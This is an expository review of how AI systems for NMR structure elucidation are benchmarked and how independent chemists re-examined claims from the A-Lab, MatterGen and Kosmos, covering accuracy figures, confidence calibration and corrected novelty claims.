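Structure Elucidator builds its candidates from rules that chemists wrote. Newer systems learn how spectra relate to structures from large numbers of examples, then propose a structure for an unknown compound. Researchers usually report a system's top-1 accuracy, the share of test cases in which it ranks the right structure first. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on measured spectra from 0% to 96%. Much of that spread comes from the tests, which differ in how simple the molecules are, how closely they resemble the training data and what the system receives besides the spectra.

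### From spectrum to structure

*NMR-Solver* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches a database and then refines what it finds. The database holds 106 million molecules from PubChem, a public chemistry database, along with hydrogen and carbon shifts predicted for each one by a neural network. Given a measured spectrum, the program retrieves molecules with similar predicted shifts, cuts them into fragments and recombines them. A single round can involve more than a billion combinations. To sort them quickly, the program gives each atom the shift it had in its original molecule, which is roughly right because a shift depends mostly on nearby atoms. It then predicts the shifts of the best combinations afresh, keeps the closest matches and repeats the process.

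To score a match, the program pairs measured signals with predicted ones in whatever way gives the highest total:

*S* = (1/√(*mn*)) Σ exp[−(*x* − *y*)² / 2σ²].

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of signals in the two spectra, *x* and *y* are the shifts in each pair, and σ is 10 ppm for carbon. A perfect match scores 1. If 19 of 20 carbons match exactly and the last is off by 10 ppm, the score is 0.98. This tolerance helps with noisy spectra, but a single large error, often the best clue to a wrong structure, barely lowers a candidate's score.

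Other systems generate the structure directly. *Atomic Diffusion Models for Small Molecule Structure Elucidation from NMR Spectra* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ChefNMR, which was trained to move the atoms of known molecules back into place after they had been displaced at random. For a new spectrum, ChefNMR starts with the atoms of the molecular formula in random positions and uses the spectrum to move them step by step until they form a molecule. *A large-scale foundation model enables simulation-to-real adaptation* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraNMR, which learned from 158 million pairs of simulated hydrogen and carbon spectra. The team first trained it to fill in chemical shifts they had hidden, then to write out structures as lines of text. *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation* (Hu, Tubb and colleagues,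 2025) describes a similar model that writes structures as text and doesn't need the molecular formula.

In *Inverse-IMPRESSION*, Jin, Armitage and colleagues (2026) inverted a network that predicts NMR data from a structure, so that it uses the data to predict which atoms are bonded. The program removes uncertain bonds and reassigns them. It also repeats the prediction with noise added to the data and ranks the resulting candidates. It uses COSY, HSQC and HMBC spectra, while NMR-Solver, ChefNMR and UltraNMR use only one-dimensional spectra.

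A language model can also reason through the evidence using chemical software. *Towards Generalizable and Evidential Nuclear Magnetic Resonance-Based Molecular Structure Elucidation* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that database searches can't identify new skeletons and that models which generate structures directly are black boxes. In *Enhancing molecular structure elucidation with reasoning-capable LLMs* (Priessner, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a chemist supplies a guess at the structure, and three programs generate alternatives from it. Another program ranks these by how well their predicted HSQC signals fit the measured ones, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 re-ranks the top five. Espejo Morales and colleagues instead give a language model the formula and roughly processed peak lists from the raw instrument files. The model's tools check whether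 a proposed structure has the right formula and the right number of distinct signals.

### Simulated and measured spectra

Large collections of measured spectra are scarce, so researchers often train and test their systems on simulated spectra. The table gives the main results. All the systems in it received the molecular formula except the one by Hu and colleagues, and possibly Inverse-IMPRESSION.

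| System | Test molecules | Spectra | Did configuration count? | Right structure ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMR-Solver | 1,000, drawn at random from a public data set | Simulated | Yes | 66.9% |
| NMR-Solver | About 450 reaction products from 2024 papers | Measured | No | 52.9% |
| ChefNMR | Natural products | Simulated | No | 40% |
| ChefNMR | 238 simple teaching compounds | Measured | No | 56% |
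| ChefNMR | Compounds from a database of some 23,000 (carbon spectra only) | Measured | No | 21% |
| Inverse-IMPRESSION | Molecules with up to 30 non-hydrogen atoms | Simulated | No | 77.8% |
| Inverse-IMPRESSION | 19 molecules | Measured | No | 53% (10 of 19) |
| Hu and colleagues | About 200,000, split at random from the training set | Simulated | No | 38.9% |

NMR-Solver's drop from simulated to measured spectra is larger than the difference between its two scores, because only the simulated test required the right configuration. When Jin, Wang and colleagues also required it for the measured spectra, the score was 31.6%. An older text-writing model that they retrained for comparison did much worse, falling from 67% on simulated spectra to 11% on measured ones. Inverse-IMPRESSION's drop is harder to judge with only 19 molecules, since the 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 19 is about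 32% to 73%.

The abstract of the ChefNMR paper gives an accuracy of "over 65%" for natural products, but that figure must count correct answers ranked below the top one, since the top answer was right only 40% of the time. All the natural-product spectra in that test were simulated, some from structures in the Natural Products Atlas. A simulated spectrum always fits the structure it came from, even if that structure is a misassignment. ChefNMR could therefore be marked correct for proposing a wrong published structure, and the test would not show whether it could have identified the real substance.

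### What the system receives besides the spectra

Priessner and colleagues tested their method on 34 molecules, starting either from the correct structure or from an isomer with a group attached in the wrong place. The table shows how many of the 34 had the correct structure ranked first.

| Spectra | Starting guess | Ranked by HSQC match alone | After DeepSeek-R1 re-ranked them |
|---|---|---|---|
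| Simulated | Correct | 29 | 32 |
| Simulated | Wrong isomer | 29 | 29 |
| Simulated, with two false peaks | Correct | 17 | 29 |
| Measured | Correct | 14 | 23 |
| Measured | Wrong isomer | 7 | 8 |

The language model helped most when the chemist's guess was right and the spectra either contained false peaks or were measured from real samples. With measured spectra and a wrong guess, it helped identify one more molecule. Anyone using the method to check a misassigned structure would be in that position, because the published structure would be wrong but similar to the right one. The relevant score is therefore 8 out of 34 (23.5%), not 23 out of 34 (67.6%). Even that score may be too high, because the team picked the NMR peaks by hand while looking at the correct structures.

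Known starting materials help too, raising NMR-Solver's accuracy on measured spectra from 52.9% to 60.2%. In *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation*, Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain on simulated spectra, from 38.9% to 85.4%, when their model also received starting materials one reaction step away from the target. A program had derived these by working backwards from the correct structure, so they were more reliably useful than a chemist's notes might be. Unrelated starting materials reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points. When a starting material was almost identical to the target, the model sometimes gave the starting material as its answer.

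Chemists who isolate a natural product don't have a list of what it was made from. They often know related compounds, but comparison with a close relative can lead to the wrong structure, as it did for macahydantoin B.

### General-purpose language models

General-purpose models have become much better at this task. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) gave them one-dimensional NMR data and the molecular formula. Models that reason before answering solved 73% to 94% of the problems, compared with 20% to 30% for those that don't. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10 of 50 harder problems with two-dimensional spectra.

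In June 2026 Anthropic published a test of its own model, Claude Opus 4.7. *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026) describes 15 problems from recent preprints. A chemist selected compounds with complete and consistent data and copied out the peak lists. Claude tried each problem three times and could offer up to three candidates per attempt. For the eight simpler compounds it received only the spectra and an accurate mass, and it found the structure every time. For the other seven it also received the starting material, because, Kamber writes, accurate prediction required it. Claude succeeded on all three attempts for four of these compounds and on two of three for the rest. In total it succeeded in 42 of 45 attempts, or 93%, not counting configuration.

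Espejo Morales and colleagues tested the same model on a different set of 15 small molecules, where its top-1 accuracy was 24%, and on 34 drug-like molecules from AstraZeneca, where it was 7%. Claude had the molecular formula but had to process the raw instrument files itself, with a programming tool but no chemical software. Only its first answer counted, and the configuration had to be right. The two tests differ so much that neither 93% nor 24% can be taken as Claude's general accuracy.

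The team's own system, using other language models, did better on the same molecules. With Kimi K2.6, it solved 81% of 236 teaching compounds, 71% of the 15 small molecules and 21% of the drug-like ones. With Qwen3.5, a smaller model, it solved only 2% of the drug-like ones. Companies have since released stronger general models. A search found no published scores for them on this task, so these figures may well understate what such models can now do.

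### What top-1 accuracy leaves out

Many of these tests don't score configuration, which accounted for 61% of the corrections in the marine survey. Kamber leaves it out because one-dimensional NMR can't establish absolute configuration. Espejo Morales and colleagues always count it, which can penalise a system for choosing the wrong mirror image even though ordinary NMR can't tell the two apart. A fairer score would require the relative configuration and accept either mirror image.

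The tests also use cleaner data than chemists often have. Jin, Wang and colleagues removed the peaks of solvents and impurities from their measured spectra. Espejo Morales and colleagues dropped a sixteenth small molecule because the sample had degraded and no longer matched its spectra. Dropping it is reasonable when comparing systems, but a chemist may not know that a sample has degraded.

Most systems also receive the correct formula. Without it, NMR-Solver's accuracy on measured spectra fell from 52.9% to 25.6%, even with configuration ignored. A wrong formula would be worse than none. The published formula of the magnificines included an extra HNO₃, so any system that kept to it would have proposed a wrong structure, and that structure would have passed the check against the formula.

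Accuracy also depends on how familiar the molecules are. Yang and colleagues tested UltraNMR on two data sets, one split at random and the other split so that the test molecules had different skeletons from the training molecules. A version without the simulated training did well on the random split but poorly on the new skeletons. Simulated training more than doubled top-1 accuracy on the random split and raised it nearly 40-fold on the new skeletons. Accuracy also falls as molecules get larger. Hu and colleagues' system included the right structure among its 15 guesses for about 73% of molecules with 20 non-hydrogen atoms, but for only about 15% of those with 40.

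In the comparison by Espejo Morales and colleagues, a model trained only on simulated spectra solved none of the 34 AstraZeneca molecules. It solved 12% after further training on similar molecules, and 31% after training on the test molecules themselves. Another specialised model reached 96% on teaching compounds after training on measured spectra, but only 15% on the AstraZeneca set.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

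A chemist could rely on a system that is often wrong if its confidence showed which answers to check. In the study by Priessner and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gave each candidate structure a confidence between 0 and 1. Its top-ranked structures had an average confidence of 0.92 when they were right and 0.87 when they were wrong, and the two groups overlapped a lot. In both of the paper's worked examples, the model gave the correct structure a confidence of 0.85, below the average for wrong top-ranked structures.

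DeepSeek-R1's confidence scores were also too high. It put the right structure first in 121 of 170 cases (71%) across the five conditions. The average confidence of its top answers must lie between 0.87 and 0.92, whatever the mix of right and wrong ones. If the scores were probabilities, about 90% of those answers should have been right.

The median score fell from about 0.92 for the first candidate to 0.20 for the fifth, and only one of 188 fifth-place candidates was correct. The scores are therefore useful for discarding weak candidates, but much less useful for deciding whether to accept the top one. According to the abstract, the scores allow "efficient triage of results", but the body of the paper includes the caveat that the overlap limits their use on their own. Repeated runs on a sample of the molecules gave the same ranking in 60% of cases.

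Other systems have more informative scores. NMR-Solver's accuracy rises steadily as the predicted spectrum matches the measured one more closely. This score can mislead when the prediction is wrong, however. For one strained molecule, NMR-Solver ranked a false structure above the real one because it had predicted the real one's shifts badly. The model by Hu and colleagues estimates the probability that a molecule contains particular small fragments, and fragments given a probability above 0.9 were present 96% of the time. That result comes from simulated spectra resembling the training data, so it may not hold for measured ones. ChefNMR gives no confidence score, and Xiong and colleagues suggest adding one.

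### Corrected structures and new compounds

Jin, Wang and colleagues write that NMR-Solver can find and correct misassigned structures in the literature. They give two examples, from a paper on making medium-sized rings from phenols and a paper on reactions of cycloheptatriene, a seven-membered ring. Novitskiy and Kutateladze had already revised both structures in 2022, in their study of peculiar reaction products. NMR-Solver predicted the revised structures and scored them much higher than the originals.

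The agreement lends the revisions some support, because NMR-Solver predicts shifts by a different method from DU8ML. But both methods rely on the same published spectra, so their results are not fully independent. Jin, Wang and colleagues also knew which two structures to test and what the answer should be. PubChem may already have contained the revised structures when they built their database. They report no new synthesis or crystal structure for either compound. To show that the program can discover errors, they would need to run it on a large set of published structures without knowing which were wrong, and then do laboratory checks on the ones it rejected.

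The program's results on the team's own unsolved compounds are better evidence. In one case, the chemists had paused a project because they couldn't identify a product from its one-dimensional spectra. NMR-Solver proposed a structure, and the team then recorded HSQC and HMBC spectra and an accurate mass, which all supported it. In another case, the program suggested that an unexpected by-product contained two chlorine atoms. An accurate mass confirmed the formula but not the positions of the chlorine atoms.

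Yang and colleagues used UltraNMR on two new natural products from plants used in Chinese medicine. For the first, a compound from *Vitex trifolia*, the model's top suggestion had the wrong formula, but the next one was correct once the team had removed it. For the second, from a magnolia, the model did not find the structure. The closest matches in its database differed from it in the size of a ring containing oxygen, and the team used them as clues. A chemist who had accepted the best match would have published a structure with the wrong ring size, as happened with macahydantoin B.

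### Why these scores can't be compared with chemists' error rates

NMR-Solver's 47% failure rate can't be compared directly with the 21% of alkaloid structures that the Denver group revised, because chemists can decline to publish a structure, while a benchmark counts every unsolved case as a failure. Suppose a chemist isolates 100 compounds, publishes structures for 60 and puts the other 40 aside. If six of the published structures are wrong, the chemist's published error rate is 10%. On a benchmark, the same chemist would have a top-1 accuracy of 54%. A system with that accuracy could match the chemist's published record only if its confidence scores identified which 40 answers to withhold.

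Chemists and these systems also work from different evidence. Chemists who publish a natural product usually have two-dimensional spectra and can run another experiment if something doesn't fit. Most of the systems had only one-dimensional spectra and no way to get more. But the systems usually had the right molecular formula and clean data, and many of the test molecules were simpler than a typical natural product.

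The two figures also come from cases selected in different ways. The Denver group did not choose its alkaloids at random. Jin, Wang and colleagues chose three to five reactions from each paper to cover a wide range of chemistry. They also treated the published structures as correct, so any wrong ones would distort the score.

The closest to a direct comparison between chemists and an AI system comes from a set of 15 small molecules that graduate students also tried to solve. The students identified 67%, while the system of Espejo Morales and colleagues identified 71% with its best language model and 67% with GPT-5.4. The difference between 67% and 71% is less than one molecule, and the students may have had infrared spectra as well. A test closer to the problem of misassignment would use the original spectra of natural products whose structures were later settled by synthesis or crystallography,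 and would let both the chemists and the systems decline to answer.

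## Outside checks of AI-run laboratories and research agents

Benchmarks test AI systems on questions whose answers researchers already know. When a system reports a new material or disease mechanism, there is no known answer to compare it with, so other scientists have to re-examine the data. They may find that the measurement was inadequate, that the system misidentified what it measured, that the result was already known, or that the data don't support the conclusion. Chemists have done this kind of check most thoroughly for the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California.

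### How the A-Lab identified its powders

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" from a list of 58 in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

The researchers drew up the list with a program that screened the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, for compounds that should be stable but had no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large collection of published crystal structures. They then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 should survive in air, and the team could easily get the ingredients for 58.

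For each of the A-Lab's targets, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and recorded its X-ray pattern in eight minutes. If the target made up half of the product or less, another program looked for a better recipe. The lab tried 355 recipes, and 130 produced their target.

In a powder's pattern, the spots from many tiny crystals merge into a row of peaks at different angles. A neural network compared each pattern with those of known compounds made of the same elements, and with the target's. The A-Lab had no measured pattern for the target, so the team simulated one from the calculated structure. To help the network identify imperfect samples, they trained it on 200 simulated versions of each compound's pattern, with flaws such as impurity peaks. The program then ran 100 copies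 of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, and took the most common answer.

Next came Rietveld refinement, a standard way of fitting a powder pattern. A program calculates the whole pattern for an assumed mixture of compounds. It then adjusts quantities such as the size of each unit cell and the amount of each compound to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ *w*(*y*_obs − *y*_calc)².

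Here *y*_obs and *y*_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and *w* is a weight that is larger for more precise measurements. In the A-Lab, an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning chose which quantities to adjust at each step. As with computed NMR spectra, a compound that nobody included in the fit might match the data equally well.

### Known compounds counted as new

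A team led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London disputed the result in a preprint on 8 January 2024, less than six weeks after the paper appeared. The published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection concerns disorder, in which two elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. As with MOFs, the calculations need a definite atom in every position, so the Materials Project lists ordered structures even for materials that are actually disordered. A known disordered material can therefore reappear in the database as a "new" ordered one. The X-ray patterns of the two versions may differ only in a few weak peaks or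 the heights of some others, so the claim to have made something new depends on those small differences.

Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems in 36 of the compounds. In these, the target made up more than half of the product. (The original 41 comprised 34 of these and seven in which the target made up less. The other two of the 36 were compounds that the team obtained only by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's products by hand.)

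| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The data give no evidence of order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but was already known | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one problem, and only one of the 36 had none.

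One example is Mg₃NiO₄, which the team made after regrinding. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce a peak at about 21°. The measured pattern has no peak there. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and can form a solid solution, a single crystal in which the two metals mix in any proportion. The unit cell of such a crystal changes size almost evenly with its composition. Its edge is 4.214 Å long in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, so a crystal with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom should have an edge of

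0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.2035 Å.

The A-Lab team's structure file gives 4.2031 Å. It also has the two metals sharing positions, although the team had listed the ordered compound as a success. The powder was very probably a solid solution of a kind chemists have studied for many years.

Other samples were harder to judge from X-rays alone. Five of the compounds were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In one of them, the third metal is tin. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so the two scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could fit the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal order should appear at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at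 10°.

In a third case, the disagreement was over which elements the compound contained. The A-Lab team's fit for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues matched all of them to chromium oxide, and fitted the rest of the pattern with a known phosphate that contains no chromium. The chromium may therefore never have entered the compound the A-Lab was trying to make. Measuring which elements were present might not have settled this, because the result is usually an average for the whole powder and these products were mixtures. Chemists normally purify a new material before they measure its composition.

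The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues recovered their data from the published graphs, which lowered its quality. They did not refit every pattern, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. A lack of evidence for order does not prove disorder, especially where X-rays could not have distinguished the two. But anyone who claims a new material has to show that known materials don't explain the data equally well, and the original paper seldom did so.

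Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three of the 58 predicted compounds (5%), though the fits for two of them were poor. Other chemists had already published all three between 2021 and 2023.

They write that AI failed to draw the right conclusions from the data, but people were responsible for some of the errors. When the automated fit was poor, the researchers analysed the pattern by hand and replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one where they suspected disorder. These manual changes account for at least some of the eight compounds in the second row of the table. People also designed the search for earlier reports and decided to call the compounds novel.

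### The correction in *Nature*

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab group soon conceded that the system did not match human standards, but still claimed that it could quickly prove that a substance can be made. Leeman and colleagues rejected that claim too, because they thought the data did not show that the predicted substances had been made.

The formal correction took about two years. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim of novelty and reported a new manual analysis of the patterns, which referees had reviewed. The analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team dropped one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the article's title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis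 of inorganic materials*.

| Count | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | The product contained the target, which the team presented as new | 41 of 58 (71%) |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | The A-Lab made the compound as predicted, even if it was already known | 3 of 58 (5%) |
| Leeman and colleagues, stricter version | The compound had never been published | 0 of 58 |
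| Corrected paper, 2026 | The product contained the target in an ordered or partly disordered form, even if it was already known | 36 of 57 (63%) |

Much of the gap between 5% and 63% comes from the definition of success. A disordered product now counts if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition as the target. That is a reasonable test of whether a robot can make a requested composition, but it does not show that the atoms are arranged as predicted.

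The two groups still disagree about what some of the powders contain. The corrected article states that a satisfactory fit to each of the 36 patterns requires including the target, while Leeman and colleagues found that known compounds could explain many of them. X-ray patterns alone may not settle the disagreement, and the corrected article recommends that future laboratories add electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

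In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues write that readers had misinterpreted the word "novel", which meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original article, in which the team described checking the novelty of each candidate against the literature and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58. In the corrected article, they acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

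The corrected article on PubMed Central, a public archive of papers, still includes a summary with the old claim that the A-Lab produced "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets".

The novelty claim therefore failed, and many of the compound identifications failed or remain in doubt. The measurements were mostly sound, but they were not enough to answer some of the questions the claims depended on.

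### The compound made to test MatterGen

A similar dispute concerns MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. In January 2025 Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft reported that they had tested their model by having one of its predictions made in the laboratory, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide with one tantalum atom for every two of chromium. The metals in the sample were disordered, but the team reported the predicted ratio and presented the compound as new.

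In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the material was essentially a compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium that chemists first reported in 1971. The two published structures look different at first but match once one is rotated by 90°. Their unit cells differ by 0.6% or less along each axis.

Microsoft's team had checked the prediction against a reference collection that included the 1971 compound, but the check did not flag the match. MatterGen's training data also included three ordered versions of that compound. Juelsholt attributes the missed match to disorder and to the different ways of drawing the same unit cell. The different metal ratios could also explain it, since a program that compares formulas would treat the two as separate compounds.

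The ratio is also in doubt. The original fit treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible. This could distort the composition, because the assumed vibration affects how much of each metal the fit finds. With realistic vibrations, Juelsholt found that tantalum filled 43% of the metal positions instead of 33%, and that leftover chromium oxide made up 10% of the sample by weight instead of 2%. By a rough calculation, the original analysis implies 2.1 chromium atoms per tantalum atom in the whole sample and Juelsholt's implies 1.8. Both are close to the intended 2, so the overall ratio can't be used to tell which analysis is right. Juelsholt accepts that his figure may be off, because he had to guess at a correction for an instrument that the original paper did not describe. When he repeated the fit with much smaller vibrations, tantalum still filled 41% of the positions.

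Even if the sample had the predicted ratio, its novelty would be debatable. Nobody had reported that exact ratio, but chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of such oxides, in which tantalum fills anywhere from 0 to about 65% of the metal positions. A program could generate any number of unreported compounds by picking ratios within that range. A new ratio might still matter if it had better properties, and MatterGen had predicted an extremely hard material. But the sample was slightly easier to compress than the known compound (a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals against 181).

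The novelty check failed here. The researchers who analysed the sample probably also measured its composition wrongly, which would be their mistake, not MatterGen's. Juelsholt's claim that MatterGen cannot distinguish its predictions from its training data goes further than his evidence. He looked through its other public predictions and found only one more group of known materials, some iron oxides that Microsoft's team had already described as probably ordered versions of disordered ones. The case shows that the novelty check can miss a known material, but not how often it does.

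### Kosmos

Scientists give Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, a data set and a research goal. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos runs many AI agents in parallel, some analysing the data and others reading papers. It then writes reports of its conclusions, citing a piece of code or a paper for every statement. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists rate 102 statements from three reports. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the percentages given in the paper. The intervals use Wilson's method, as for the Denver group's check of alkaloids.

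| Type of statement | How the scientists judged it | Rated accurate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis on the same data | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74–92% |
| Literature review | Searched for support in published papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | Considered whether the conclusion followed from the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36–77% |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 71–86% |

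Interpretation was the weakest step, and the gap between interpretation and data analysis is probably not due to chance alone. But 19 statements are too few to measure the rate well, and statements from the same report may share a mistake, as the structures assigned to related alkaloids can.

The rejected statements failed in different ways. In data from cooled and normally warm mice, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between certain fats and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. A scientist who repeated the analysis found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the real correlation was weak and not significant. In another statement, Kosmos interpreted a change in some membrane fats as an adaptation to cold. These fats made up 31.0% of the total in the cooled mice, 30.6% in the untreated mice and 30.0% in the warm mice. The rater saw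 no good evidence that so small a difference mattered.

The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to look for evidence themselves, which is a strength of the test. The sampling is less convincing. The instructions to the scientists describe the statements as a random sample, but the company had chosen the three reports as "representative" without explaining how. The paper calls the scientists independent but doesn't name them. It credits ten of its authors, one of them from Edison, with evaluating Kosmos's output, but doesn't make clear whether they rated these statements.

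Some of the rating rules may have raised the scores. A scientist could answer "unsure", but if the statement was badly worded or lacked information, the company clarified it and asked for a definite answer. The scientist was then rating a better statement than the one Kosmos had written. When judging interpretations, the scientists were told to assume that the underlying results were correct. A sensible conclusion from a faulty analysis could pass, so the share of interpretations that are true may be below 58%.

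Mitchener and colleagues write that each discovery Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims. At an accuracy of 79.4% per statement, about five of them would be wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.794²⁵, or about 0.3%. Many errors would concern details and not change the main conclusion, but a reader can't tell which ones matter without checking. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that can do this checking reliably.

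They also present seven discoveries that they examined more closely. Three reproduce other researchers' findings that Kosmos had not read. In one of these, on the cooled mice, Kosmos identified the same main chemical pathway as the original researchers. It also ruled out another explanation, that the brain was making more of certain molecules from scratch. The team points out that the data could not establish this, because the measurements showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

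To check a new finding about why certain brain cells become vulnerable with age, the team had its own data-analysis agent test the claim five times. All five runs supported it, as did five more on another group's mouse data. The second data set is useful independent evidence, but the repeated runs are much weaker evidence because each used the same agent that Kosmos relies on and started from the conclusion it was supposed to test.

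The 102 ratings did not cover novelty, which collaborating research groups judged separately and only for findings they had already picked out as valuable. The ratings also could not have exposed a misidentified substance. Other software had matched the signals from the mouse brains to named compounds before Kosmos received the data. The scientists who repeated its analyses worked from the same table, so if one of those names was wrong, they would have reproduced the error and marked the statement as supported.

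## Does the chemical record tell us how far to trust AI?

Chemists were making some of the same mistakes as the A-Lab and Kosmos long before either existed, which suggests an argument about AI in general:

1. Trained chemists with good data published wrong structures often enough to matter.
2. Peer review and internal consistency did not catch these errors, but independent evidence did.
3. AI systems that draw conclusions from incomplete data face the same kind of problem.
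4. So nobody should treat an AI system's claim as confirmed just because it is fluent, consistent and confident.

### Experts, referees and independent evidence

There is good evidence that published structures are wrong often enough to matter, but not for a precise error rate. The corrections imply a minimum of about 1%. A chemist who looks up a single structure can probably accept that rate, but a team that trains a program on all 36,545 compounds in the Natural Products Atlas would be giving it hundreds of false examples. Some of the wrong structures, such as the one for macahydantoin B, were based on good data, but others, such as the one for cryptospirolepine, were not.

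Published errors show that peer review can miss wrong structures, but not how many it catches, because the errors that referees stop mostly leave no trace. Suppose chemists submit 1,000 structures, 100 of them wrong, and referees stop 80 of the wrong ones. The journals then publish 920 structures, of which 20 are wrong. Someone reading the journals could find all 20 errors and still not know that the referees had caught 80% of the original 100.

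Independent evidence sometimes came from existing data. In the marine survey, about a third of the corrections came from reinterpreting the NMR data or from computer-aided methods, which often need no new measurements. Novitskiy and Kutateladze revised the structures of all 35 of their alkaloids using spectra that other chemists had published.

Some of those alkaloids came from the leaves and bark of the plant *Pellacalyx saccardianus*. Their discoverers had placed a formyl group (a carbon bonded to a hydrogen and double-bonded to an oxygen) on a nitrogen. The carbon's signal was at about 180 ppm, much too high for that group. The discoverers could have compared it with the signal in a correctly assigned compound from the same series, which was at 157.4 ppm. Novitskiy and Kutateladze revised the structures by replacing the oxygen with sulphur.

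Chemists found the error with a test that the wrong structure could fail. Checking a structure against the same links they used to build it doesn't provide such a test. A recalculation can be enough, but a new sample or a new kind of measurement is usually better, because a recalculation inherits any mistakes in the published data.

### What carries over from chemists to AI

An AI system that identifies a compound from its spectrum must solve the same inverse problem as a chemist. Koyama reports results for the best current system that predicts how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. The system predicts a spectrum for each candidate structure and ranks the candidates by how closely their predicted spectra match the measured one. It ranked the right structure first for 40.0% of the spectra in a random test set, and for 33.5% when the test molecules came from structural families missing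 from its training data. Both figures apply only when the right structure is among the candidates, which may not be the case for a new compound.

Other AI errors have little to do with incomplete data. When Kosmos apparently mixed up the values for some mice, the right answer was in the table. Anyone can find that kind of mistake by repeating the analysis, without new evidence about the mice. The comparison with chemistry therefore applies only to conclusions that the data leave open.

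AI might also avoid one of the chemists' main mistakes, never considering the right structure. Novitskiy and Kutateladze used chemical intuition to choose a small set of candidates, but they suggest their method is fast enough to screen huge computer-generated sets instead. They warn, however, that this screening would have missed some of their revised structures because the published formula was wrong. For the *Pellacalyx* compounds, a program could have listed every possible isomer with an oxygen and still missed the right structure, which contains sulphur.

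A longer list also contains more wrong structures that happen to fit the data. Suppose one wrong structure in 1,000 fits as well as the right one does. A chemist who considers ten candidates will rarely come across such a structure, but a program that checks 100,000 will find about 100. The program's list gives a better idea of how many structures fit the data, but somebody still has to choose among them. In the random test that Koyama cites, the right structure was among the top ten for 92% of the spectra. For about half of all the spectra, then, the system ranked the right structure in the top ten but not first.

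The error rates themselves don't carry over. An error rate depends on the problems as well as on the person or system solving them. Suppose a chemist gets 95% of easy molecules right and 60% of hard ones. If nine molecules in ten are easy, the error rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

If only half are easy, the same chemist's error rate is 22.5%. The Denver group's estimates for difficult classes of molecules would not apply to easier ones, let alone to a language model that reads medical papers. An AI system will face a different mix of problems, have different strengths and differ in when it declines to answer. Where someone has measured a system's errors directly, as with Kosmos, that figure is a much better starting point than any error rate from chemistry, though it too applies only to similar tasks.

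### When agreeing checks share their errors

People can run an AI system many times and see whether it gives the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer science course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Each person asked the same question 50 times. On hard multiple-choice science questions, the largest version usually gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, but in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so strong agreement made the answer only slightly more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 is far behind current models, and a few of the official answers may be wrong, so the 48% is not a reliable estimate for newer systems.

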